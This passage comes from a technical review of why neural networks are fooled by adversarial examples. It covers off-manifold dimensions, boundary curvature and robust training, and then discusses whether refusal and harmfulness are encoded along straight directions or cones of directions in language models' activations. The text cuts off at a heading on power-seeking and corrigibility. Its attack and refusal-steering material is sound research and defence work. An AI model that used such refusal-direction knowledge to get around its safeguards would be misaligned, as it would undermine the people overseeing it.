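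$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

flips the class, where $k'$ counts the active neurons that push towards the other class. If each coordinate is of size about 1, an input has length about $\sqrt{d}$. For the examples nearest the boundary, $|N(x_0)|$ grows only like a power of $\log d$, because training nearly stops once the network classifies every example correctly by a comfortable margin. In high enough dimensions the change is therefore tiny compared with the input. Its direction, apart from the sign, is the same for every input: it is the sum of all the leftover parts, each with the sign of its output weight. Flat data can thus produce a universal attack.

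The proof of the flip requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. For inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their technique. Even so, the theorem establishes a mechanism but not how much it matters in a real classifier.

The argument doesn't require curvature. Melamed and colleagues pose the case of a general curved manifold as an open problem, but their theorem already covers some curved data, because it requires only that $P$ contain the data. A circle lying in a plane through the origin of a 100-dimensional space leaves 98 dimensions empty, just as a flat disc in that plane would. If the circle twisted through more dimensions, training would leave the weights untouched in fewer directions, which would help the defender if anything. The open part concerns directions such as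 that of a radius, which is perpendicular to the circle at one point but parallel to it at another.

Real images only roughly fit the flat assumption. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them) capture 95% of the variance, and the rest capture the other 5%.

Empty dimensions also don't make a network vulnerable by themselves. Melamed and colleagues show that starting from smaller random weights, or adding a penalty that shrinks all weights during training, reduces the slope in the empty directions. They tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Attacks perpendicular to the data and unrestricted attacks then needed larger changes, while attacks within the 32 dimensions were hardly affected.

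### A boundary that hugs the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a picture of what happens in deeper networks. In this picture, all natural images are points on a thin horizontal sheet, with patches of cats and patches of guacamole. They argue that the decision boundary lies almost along the sheet, dipping slightly below the cats and rising slightly above the guacamole, rather than cutting vertically through the sheet between the patches.

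In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to the sheet, which they call clinging, and then makes shallow dents in the boundary to put each example on the correct side, which they call dimpling. Shallow dents are easier to learn than a winding boundary, but they leave every cat picture a short vertical step from the guacamole side. The step looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures.

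Shamir and colleagues could plot both phases with synthetic data in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, because a random boundary in a high-dimensional space passes close to most points, so the clinging phase is harder to confirm.

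They also compared attacks along the sheet with attacks that leave it. To approximate the sheet, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and took the directions in which the reconstruction moves when those numbers change. Attacks confined to the perpendicular directions needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones. Attacks along the sheet needed about four to six times as much:

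| Data set | Dimensions of the fitted sheet | Distance needed along the sheet, relative to an unrestricted attack | Expected ratio if the sheet's directions had average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column gives a baseline. If an attacker may use only $k$ of $n$ dimensions, and the network is as sensitive in those as it is on average, the usable slope is multiplied by $\sqrt{k/n}$ and the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n/k}$. Some measured ratios are above this baseline and some are below. The unrestricted perturbations were also about as perpendicular to the sheet as random vectors would be. So off-manifold directions seem to matter mainly because there are so many of them, which fits poorly with the model, in which networks develop especially steep slopes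 in those directions.

The fitted sheet is also crude. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while an off-manifold attack needed a change of only about 0.3. The sheet's directions therefore come from a surface that is much farther from the image than the attack moves it.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

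Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights can't be the main cause. If training runs long enough, the weights grow until sums of training inputs dominate them, so the random leftovers stop mattering. Real training stops before then, but they wanted an explanation that also holds at convergence.

Haldar and colleagues model the data as clusters with few intrinsic dimensions, each with a random offset that extends into all the dimensions of the input space (the ambient dimensions). A network can learn to recognise a cluster partly by its offset, which is constant within the cluster but which an attacker can change. They prove, for two-layer ReLU networks at convergence, that the change an off-manifold attack needs per pixel shrinks towards zero as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows.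 The total length of that change levels off, though, and their bound for attacks along the data has a similar or slightly smaller length. Off-manifold attacks therefore have the advantage only when changes are measured by the largest change to any pixel.

To widen the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension without altering the content, they added constant grey borders to MNIST digits, which leaves all distances between images unchanged. As the border widened, smaller total changes fooled the network, until the effect levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. From 64 to 320 pixels a side, the number of ambient dimensions grew 25-fold while the estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31, and the networks became easier to fool. This second test is weaker evidence because it held the change per pixel fixed, which allows a total change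 five times as large in Euclidean length at the highest resolution.

Compressing images to their main components before training is meant to remove directions that lead away from the data. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, note that this has not made classifiers as robust as expected, and they attribute the failure to slow learning. Suppose a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs a feature that varies little, such as having a beak. For simple linear models, they prove that the number of gradient steps needed to learn the second feature grows with the square of the ratio between the first feature's spread and the second's. A classifier can therefore be almost perfectly accurate long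 before its decision boundary has moved a safe distance from the data.

If attacks work by leaving the thin region where data lie, training for much longer should make networks robust. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network resisted about 60% of attacks at the standard strength of 8 levels out of 255 per pixel, where such networks normally resist almost none. That would beat the 47% reported for a well-known adversarially trained network, but the experiment used only one attack, which follows the slope of the loss. When the loss is almost zero, the slope may be too small to follow even if adversarial examples are nearby, so the result needs to be tested with attacks that don't rely on the slope. Networks with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations, showed no improvement.

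Extra dimensions may also do less harm than the gap suggests. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple image model that a convolutional network can learn the low intrinsic dimension of the clean images despite fairly strong background noise. The result concerns the rank of the network's weights and doesn't establish resistance to attack.

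### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the region that a network assigns to a class instead of the region that the data occupy. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D \;:\; p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

the set of all possible images that the network assigns to $c$ with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of $c$ until it passes 0.9.

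They describe the size of this region mainly by its participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

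For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with no resistance to attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the natural images of each class, it was about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. On ImageNet, a standard network reached more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had equally large regions, even for a string of random letters instead of "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The network confidently labels as cats vast numbers of images that people would see as noise.

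The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which isn't intrinsic dimension in the usual sense. The region has the full 3,072 intrinsic dimensions for every network, because confidence varies continuously and any image above the threshold is therefore surrounded by others above it. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 means the search hardly had to change its starting noise. This is still striking, but it means that "high dimension" and "close to every image" are nearly the same finding for such a network, which weakens the claim that one causes the other.

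Salvatore and colleagues argue for the causal link with a simplified model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of the cube, and ask how far a random image is from it. In each coordinate, the difference between two random points has variance $1/12+1/12=1/6$. In the $D-d$ dimensions that the ellipsoid doesn't occupy, nothing reduces this difference, so they contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the squared distance. In the other $d$ dimensions, the random image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. Together,

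$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for those that use all 3,072. (The formula itself drops further, to about 11, because it treats a very uneven ellipsoid as a sphere.) Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

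The model reproduces the trend but not the scale of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a change of length about 7, whereas shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels out of 255 produces a change of length 1.7.

They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks that resisted more attacks had perceptual manifolds with lower participation ratios, and random images were farther from those manifolds. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern across networks. Robust ImageNet models showed similar trends.

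Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 of natural images. Samples from most perceptual manifolds looked like noise, but in a network that resisted 71% of attacks, samples from a few classes were recognisable animals, such as deer, whose class had a participation ratio of 80. The relationship between participation ratio and robustness is loose, though, since another network resisted 43% of attacks even though its ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016. None of the 18 networks had been trained to shrink its perceptual manifolds, so the correlation doesn't show whether doing so would make a network robust.

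### Errors on the manifold

Inputs on the data manifold can also fool a network. Gilmer and colleagues found such errors in their two-spheres experiment, and Salvatore and colleagues cite similar findings from 2019 by David Stutz and colleagues. Shamir and colleagues found that perturbations along their fitted sheet changed images in meaningful ways, for instance by opening the loops of an 8 to make it look like a 2. If a person would also call the changed image a 2, the network hasn't made a mistake. If a person would still call it an 8, the network has failed on a plausible image, and more data of the same kind could help. Ordinary data can't correct errors in this way on images that never occur naturally.

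One experiment has supported both views. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images of each class so that a network misclassified them, labelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network classified ordinary images fairly well. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain real but fragile patterns that help to predict the class. In the dimpled model, the altered cat images labelled "guacamole" lie slightly below the sheet. The new boundary has to pass above them but can still pass below the original cat images, which the new network then classifies as cats. Each explanation may hold for different attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use fragile predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

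Off-manifold attacks may transfer less well between models. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that when an attacker develops a perturbation on one image model, its off-manifold part exploits quirks of that model and often fails on others. This seems reasonable if the weakness comes from random starting weights, which differ between networks. But that source would make it harder to explain why attacks transfer as much as they do, which Shamir and colleagues list as their main open problem.

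### Dimension or curvature?

Every mechanism described so far works in flat geometry. Melamed and colleagues assume a flat subspace, and Haldar and colleagues use clusters that are flat apart from noise. Salvatore and colleagues use a solid ellipsoid inside a flat subspace, and their distance formula depends on dimension and size. None of these experiments varied curvature while holding dimension fixed, so they don't show whether curving the data would increase vulnerability.

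The comparison across robust networks can't separate the two either. Most of these networks are robust because of adversarial training, which also straightens the paths that natural videos trace through a network's activations. Harrington and colleagues found that training against stronger attacks straightened the paths more, while higher accuracy on ordinary images did not predict straighter paths. A version of the ResNet-50 image network made robust only to image shifts showed little straightening. Plotting robustness against curvature instead of participation ratio might therefore show a similar trend.

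Dimensions can also differ in how much they matter to an attack, so counting them isn't enough. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), removing seven of 784 input directions from small perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their adversarial effect, while removing seven random ones did almost nothing. A defender might gain more from finding the few sensitive directions than from reducing the total number of dimensions.

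All of this evidence comes from synthetic data and image models. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make a language model predict it with high probability, but they leave measuring this to future work. Mackey and colleagues proved that a network has freedom in how it behaves off the data manifold, but they note that, for the internal activations of language models, regularisation and the network's limited capacity keep this behaviour from being arbitrary.

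## Are models with more curved decision boundaries easier to fool?

Image classifiers with ordinary training have more curved decision boundaries than adversarially trained ones, and they are much easier to fool. Curvature is a plausible cause, although bending a boundary mostly changes how many directions lead across it and can leave the shortest distance to it unchanged. The main experiment on cause and effect flattened the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, rather than the boundary.

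### Measuring the bend

For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the boundary between two classes is a 3,071-dimensional surface, so it can bend by a different amount in each direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, describe the usual way to measure this bending. They find the boundary point nearest to an image. The line from the image to that point meets the boundary at a right angle, and its direction is called the normal. They then pick a direction along the boundary and cut the surface with the plane that contains that direction and the normal. The cut is an ordinary curve, and its curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point.

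The shape operator covers all directions at once. It is a matrix that takes a small step along the boundary and returns the change in the normal. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, in which the normal tips forwards or backwards without tilting sideways. The rates of tipping are the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature. Let $F=f_i-f_j$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong one, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ in the boundary is then

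$$\kappa(v)=-\frac{v^{\top}Hv}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

The sign of the curvature follows the convention of Paiton and colleagues. Curvature is positive where the boundary curves towards the image, as a sphere does around a point inside it, negative where the boundary curves away, and zero where it is locally flat.

The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere and the scores bend only where the linear pieces meet. To measure curvature despite this, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth substitute for ReLU, while the earlier papers compared slopes at two nearby points.

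### What a bend does to random directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance 1 from an image with 3,072 dimensions. The shortest attack follows the normal and has length 1. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, with a component along it of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, so it has to travel roughly 55 times as far to reach the boundary. (That is a typical figure. The median is about 82, even if directions that point away from the boundary may be reversed.)

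Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the same rule holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also prove this for attacks confined to a random $m$ of the $d$ dimensions. As in the baseline for attacks along the fitted sheet, these need a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the shortest one, or about 10 times if $m$ is 1% of $d$.

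Now let the boundary be a sphere of radius $R$ that wraps around the image, with its nearest point still at distance 1. A direction whose component along the normal is $a$ meets the sphere after a distance of

$$t=-a(R-1)+\sqrt{a^2(R-1)^2+2R-1}.$$

| Boundary | Curvature | Shortest successful change | Distance in a typical random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 55 |
| Sphere, $R=1{,}000$ | 0.001 | 1 | 30 |
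| Sphere, $R=100$ | 0.01 | 1 | 12 |
| Sphere, $R=10$ | 0.1 | 1 | 4.2 |

A slight bend therefore makes random directions far more effective without making the best attack any shorter. But the distance to the boundary limits how tight the bend can be. Paiton and colleagues point out that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature is larger than the point's distance from the image. If the bend were tighter, another part of the boundary would be closer.

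Negative curvature protects against random directions just as effectively. Suppose the boundary is the surface of a ball of radius 100, again at distance 1. A direction hits the ball only if its component along the normal is at least 0.14, which is nearly eight times the typical value. Fewer than one random direction in a trillion hits the ball. If the radius is 1,000, about 0.7% of random directions hit it.

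The principal curvatures of a real decision boundary differ. A random direction mixes them about equally, so the curvature along it is close to the mean curvature. An attacker who can choose directions may instead look for the few in which the boundary curves most sharply.

In practice, decision boundaries curve very little within random subspaces. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measured four networks on 1,000 images each. In random subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the distance to the boundary was on average 1.04 to 1.10 times what it would be if the boundary were flat.

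### Mostly flat, with a lean away from the image

Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues in 2017 fit this. They computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks, LeNet and NiN. Most were close to zero, and the rest tended to be negative. This agrees with their results on networks trained on ImageNet. If a class region were convex, its boundary would never bow away from the images inside, and every mixture of images from the region would stay in it. Random mixtures of two images stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

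The few strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images, and the classifier was more sensitive to changes along them. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these directions from 100 training images. For LeNet, the part of an adversarial perturbation that lay in the subspace they span had 0.64 of the perturbation's full length, compared with 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two natural images.

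They also used the sign of the curvature to detect attacks. A boundary that curves away from a point on one side curves around a point on the other, so the mean curvature changes from negative to positive when a perturbation moves an image just across the boundary. This test detected small perturbations with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Its accuracy fell when they made the perturbations two or five times as long, and an attacker who knew about the test could easily make the same change.

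Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed measurements so far. They used two ResNet architectures trained on CIFAR-10, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They measured curvature in the smaller architecture, ResNet-50, for 50 of the 100 images around which they had measured distances, using ten perpendicular adversarial directions per image.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. These curvatures were more extreme in subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random subspaces. The naturally trained network's boundary tended to have negative mean curvature in both the full pixel space and the adversarial subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, but less so in random subspaces. Results were largely similar in a check of the larger architecture on ten images.

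Adversarial training also moved the boundary much farther away. A change of length 0.25 in the most sensitive direction reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, but reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 90.83% to 79.93%. In the tenth most sensitive direction, a change of the same length still reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 10.48% but had no effect on the adversarially trained network.

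Paiton and colleagues conclude that more vulnerable networks have more curved decision boundaries. This is right about the amount of curvature, but its direction makes it hard to conclude that curvature causes the vulnerability. The boundaries bow away from the image, so more random directions would cross them if they were flattened without being moved. The more obvious reason that adversarially trained networks resist attack is that their boundaries are farther from the image.

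They also argue that earlier papers calculated curvature incorrectly, and they tested the older formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be $1/R$. A formula that Ben Poole and colleagues used in 2016 was off by 0.1 on average for a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. The formula also counts the normal direction, which adds an unwanted zero to the list of ten curvatures and accounts for exactly this error. The error would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions. A formula from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on the same sphere, because as printed it doesn't rescale the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same expression in 2017. They describe it as a projection, which it is only after rescaling, so the mistake may be only in the text. Both groups found a lean towards negative curvature, which is reassuring.

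### Too straight or too curved?

An older hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to excessive linearity, the opposite of curvature, combined with high dimension. It comes from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, and Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) summarise it in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. A linear score multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so if an attacker nudges every pixel slightly in whichever direction helps, all the effects add up. With $n$ weights of equal size, the total effect is about $\sqrt{n}$ times that of random nudges of the same size. For 3,072 pixels, this is the same factor of 55 as before.

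Jetley and colleagues also mention that Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin used toy problems to dispute the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin instead blamed overfitting and the angle at which the boundary meets the data.

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argued that large curvature makes networks vulnerable to a single perturbation that works on most images. They began with flat boundaries, which are vulnerable as well. If the boundary normals near different images all lie close to one $m$-dimensional subspace, some universal direction crosses most of the boundaries at a distance that grows with $\sqrt{m}$, though an attacker may have to add the perturbation to some images and subtract it from others. In a linear classifier with $L$ classes, the normals span only $L-1$ dimensions. In deep networks they span more, and the theory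 for flat boundaries then predicts longer universal perturbations than attackers need.

Their second theorem assumes an $m$-dimensional subspace in which the boundary near most images has positive curvature of at least $\kappa$ in most directions. If the nearest boundary point is always at distance 1, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

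When $m$ is large, the second term dominates. It grows with the square root of the radius of curvature, as the distance does in the sphere example.

They tested this on LeNet by using 100 images to find the shared directions with the most positive curvature. Random vectors from the subspace of those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. An existing algorithm for universal perturbations did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of normals, which ignores curvature, did worse. The curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN also overlapped, which would help explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

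This is compatible with a negative mean curvature, because a few strongly positive directions barely affect an average over all 3,071. It also supports the geometric account, in which positive curvature matters for universality and the theorem takes the smallest successful change as given.

The experiment shows that strongly curved directions are effective to attack, but not that a network without them would be safer and just as accurate. Jetley and colleagues found that several networks use such directions to tell classes apart. Moving images along a positively curved direction made the network assign more and more of them to one particular class, such as "frog", and moving them along a negatively curved one drove them out of the class. Flat directions had almost no effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested suppressing the shared curved directions to make networks robust, but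 Jetley and colleagues found that removing them reduces accuracy. Curvature may therefore mainly indicate which input directions a network uses to classify images.

### Flattening the loss

The curvature of the boundary is different from the curvature of the model's score or loss along the path an attack takes. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but its usual training loss is curved in the direction perpendicular to that boundary. If a score is the distance from a fixed point, the boundary is a sphere, but the score rises at a constant rate along every radius.

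Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied the loss. Let $c$ be the increase in loss that changes the network's answer, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the image, and $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss there. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the shortest successful change $r^*$ satisfies

$$\|r^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right),$$

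with equality when the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. Take $c=1$ and a gradient of length 1. With almost no curvature the bound is 1, and with $\nu=4$ it is 0.5, because the loss gets steeper as the attacker climbs. So the curvature of the loss can affect the smallest successful change, which the curvature of the boundary left alone in the sphere example.

Their measurements are also evidence against excessive linearity as a full explanation. They compared a one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear, with a 20-step attack that can follow its curves. Both could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 0.2% under the 20-step attack, so its loss was far from linear even within that range. After a short period of adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the more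 robust network was also the more linear one.

Goodfellow and colleagues could still be right that a linear model in many dimensions is vulnerable. A model without curvature can be easy to fool if its gradient is large enough, since the bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shrinks as the gradient grows.

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks to have low curvature without training them on attacked images. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step away, and adds a penalty for the difference to the training loss. They applied it to already trained networks for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, then attacked with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel:

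| Network and training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked that the penalty doesn't just hide the gradients that attacks follow. The WideResNet's accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 attack steps and was 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% reported for adversarial training.

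They conclude that reduced curvature causes the robustness and is not just a by-product of adversarial training. The penalty alone recovered most of the benefit, so reduced curvature is unlikely to be only a by-product. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. A network can also reduce the penalty by making its loss less steep everywhere, and by the same bound a gentler slope itself improves robustness. The short step also follows the direction of a one-step attack, so the method has something in common with adversarial training. And because the penalty acts on the loss, the experiment doesn't show what flattening only the boundary would do.

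Other methods provide similarly limited evidence about the boundary. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes training with a cap on how fast a network's gradient can change, which guarantees a radius around each image within which no attack can succeed. The version that needs less computation uses layers that can't increase distances, so it limits steepness as well as curvature. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images late in training, and *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that using individual units with low curvature largely prevented this. A clean test would vary the boundary's curvature while keeping its distance from the images fixed, and neither method does this.

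### Flat in one space, curved in another

Whether a boundary is curved also depends on where one looks. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, consider classifiers whose last step is linear. If $h$ is the final internal representation, and classes $m$ and $n$ have weights $w_m, w_n$ and offsets $b_m, b_n$, the boundary between them is

$$(w_m-w_n)\cdot h+(b_m-b_n)=0,$$

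which is flat. An image classifier of this kind can have a curved boundary in pixel space only because its earlier layers bend the space. A language model chooses its next token in the same way, with the vocabulary as its classes, so the boundary between any two next tokens is flat at the end of the network, however it curves in earlier layers.

Whether a model has refused or answered depends on its whole reply, which takes many token choices to produce. Liang and colleagues calculate that Qwen-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has about $10^{169{,}790}$ decision regions if each possible sequence of the maximum length counts as a class. Nobody can directly map the boundaries between that many regions, so researchers who study the geometry of refusal mostly examine the activations of individual layers.

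## Are refusal and harmfulness encoded along straight lines or curves?

Language models arrange some quantities, such as ages and averages, along curves in activation space, but the evidence about refusal and harmfulness fits flat geometry. That evidence includes the discovery of several directions, and even whole cones of directions, that control refusal.

### What would count as a curve

Suppose a feature has a value $z$, such as how harmful a request is. In a linear encoding, changing $z$ moves the activation $x$ along one fixed direction $r$:

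$$x = x_0 + z\,r.$$

In a curved encoding, $x = x_0 + c(z)$, and the direction in which $c$ moves turns as $z$ changes.

Many results are evidence against the first formula without supporting the second. A model may have several directions that each change whether it refuses. If every mixture of those directions with non-negative weights also changes refusal, the mixtures form a cone. The direction that changes refusal may also depend on the input, for instance because requests about weapons and requests about fraud sit in separate clusters. Moving along a curve requires a direction that depends on position, but separate clusters can have different directions without any curve joining them.

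A cone of directions is a nonlinear encoding, but it is flat by the tangent test of Mackey and colleagues. The cone contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points, so the vector from the origin to a point inside the cone lies in the tangent space at that point.

Researchers need at least three ordered values to detect a curve, because the averages of two groups always lie on a straight line. Most work on refusal compares only two groups, harmful and harmless prompts.

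### Averages, months and ages

In their number task, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from nine bell curves, with averages from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the bell curve. The activations for the nine averages traced a bent path. When the researchers instead kept the average at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, the activations traced a second bent path, perpendicular to the first. Other Llama models and two other model families showed similar shapes.

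Sarfati and colleagues' most direct evidence that the path is curved is that pushing the activations in a straight line from an average of 300 to 500 made the predictions spread too widely. If the path were straight, the push would have passed through the activations for lists that actually average 500, and the spread would have stayed near 100. They don't measure the curvature with a single number.

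The wide spread doesn't prove that the push took the model into states it never reaches naturally. In another experiment, the list's average switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The unsteered model's predictions moved to the new average quickly, but they also widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight push certainly leaves the path for a standard deviation of 100, but it may still stay near states that the model occupies when it is unsure.

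The finding that a probe separating 300 from 350 gets worse further along the path is weaker evidence of a bend than it looks. A fixed cut-off between 300 and 350 puts 400 and 450 on the same side, so the probe couldn't tell them apart even if all nine averages lay on a straight line.

Flat boundaries can separate curved data, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking. Probes that choose among the nine averages were 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate at the last. Sarfati and colleagues explain this with a helicoid, the shape of a spiral ramp. If a point's class depends only on how far it lies along one axis, a plane separates the classes perfectly, however much the ramp twists.

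Wurgaft and colleagues compared the shape of the activations with the shape of the model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes four months after January, with similar questions about weekdays, letters and ages. For each task, they fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the average output probabilities. They tested whether distances along the activation curve or straight-line distances better matched distances along the output curve. They also steered the model from one value to another along both routes and added up how far the outputs were from the output curve. A lower total means more natural answers.

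| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The near-perfect correlations along the curve probably result largely from how the distances are measured. Both distances grow with each step through an ordered list, so evenly spaced values would give a correlation of 1 whatever the shape of the two curves. Correlation is also not very sensitive to bending. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, straight-line distances and distances around the circle correlate at 0.99. The 0.36 for ages is harder to dismiss, because it means that straight-line distance is a poor predictor of how many years separate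 two ages.

The steering results are better evidence, since straight steering strayed about 2.8 times as far on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths lay closer to the fitted activation curve than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. However, they used layer 28 of 32, where the activations are close to becoming an answer, so some resemblance between the activation and output curves is expected. Gupta and colleagues' objection that the arcs between weekdays come from the fitting also applies to months and letters, though ages are closer to a continuous quantity.

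In another task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. The activations formed a dome-like sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet mostly changed the predicted row, and moving along the other mostly changed the column. Unlike the weekday loop, a sheet can have intrinsic curvature because it has two coordinates.

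These tasks show that models can store a feature along a curved set and that the curve can affect behaviour, but none of the tasks involves a safety concept.

### Power-seeking, corrigibility and tone

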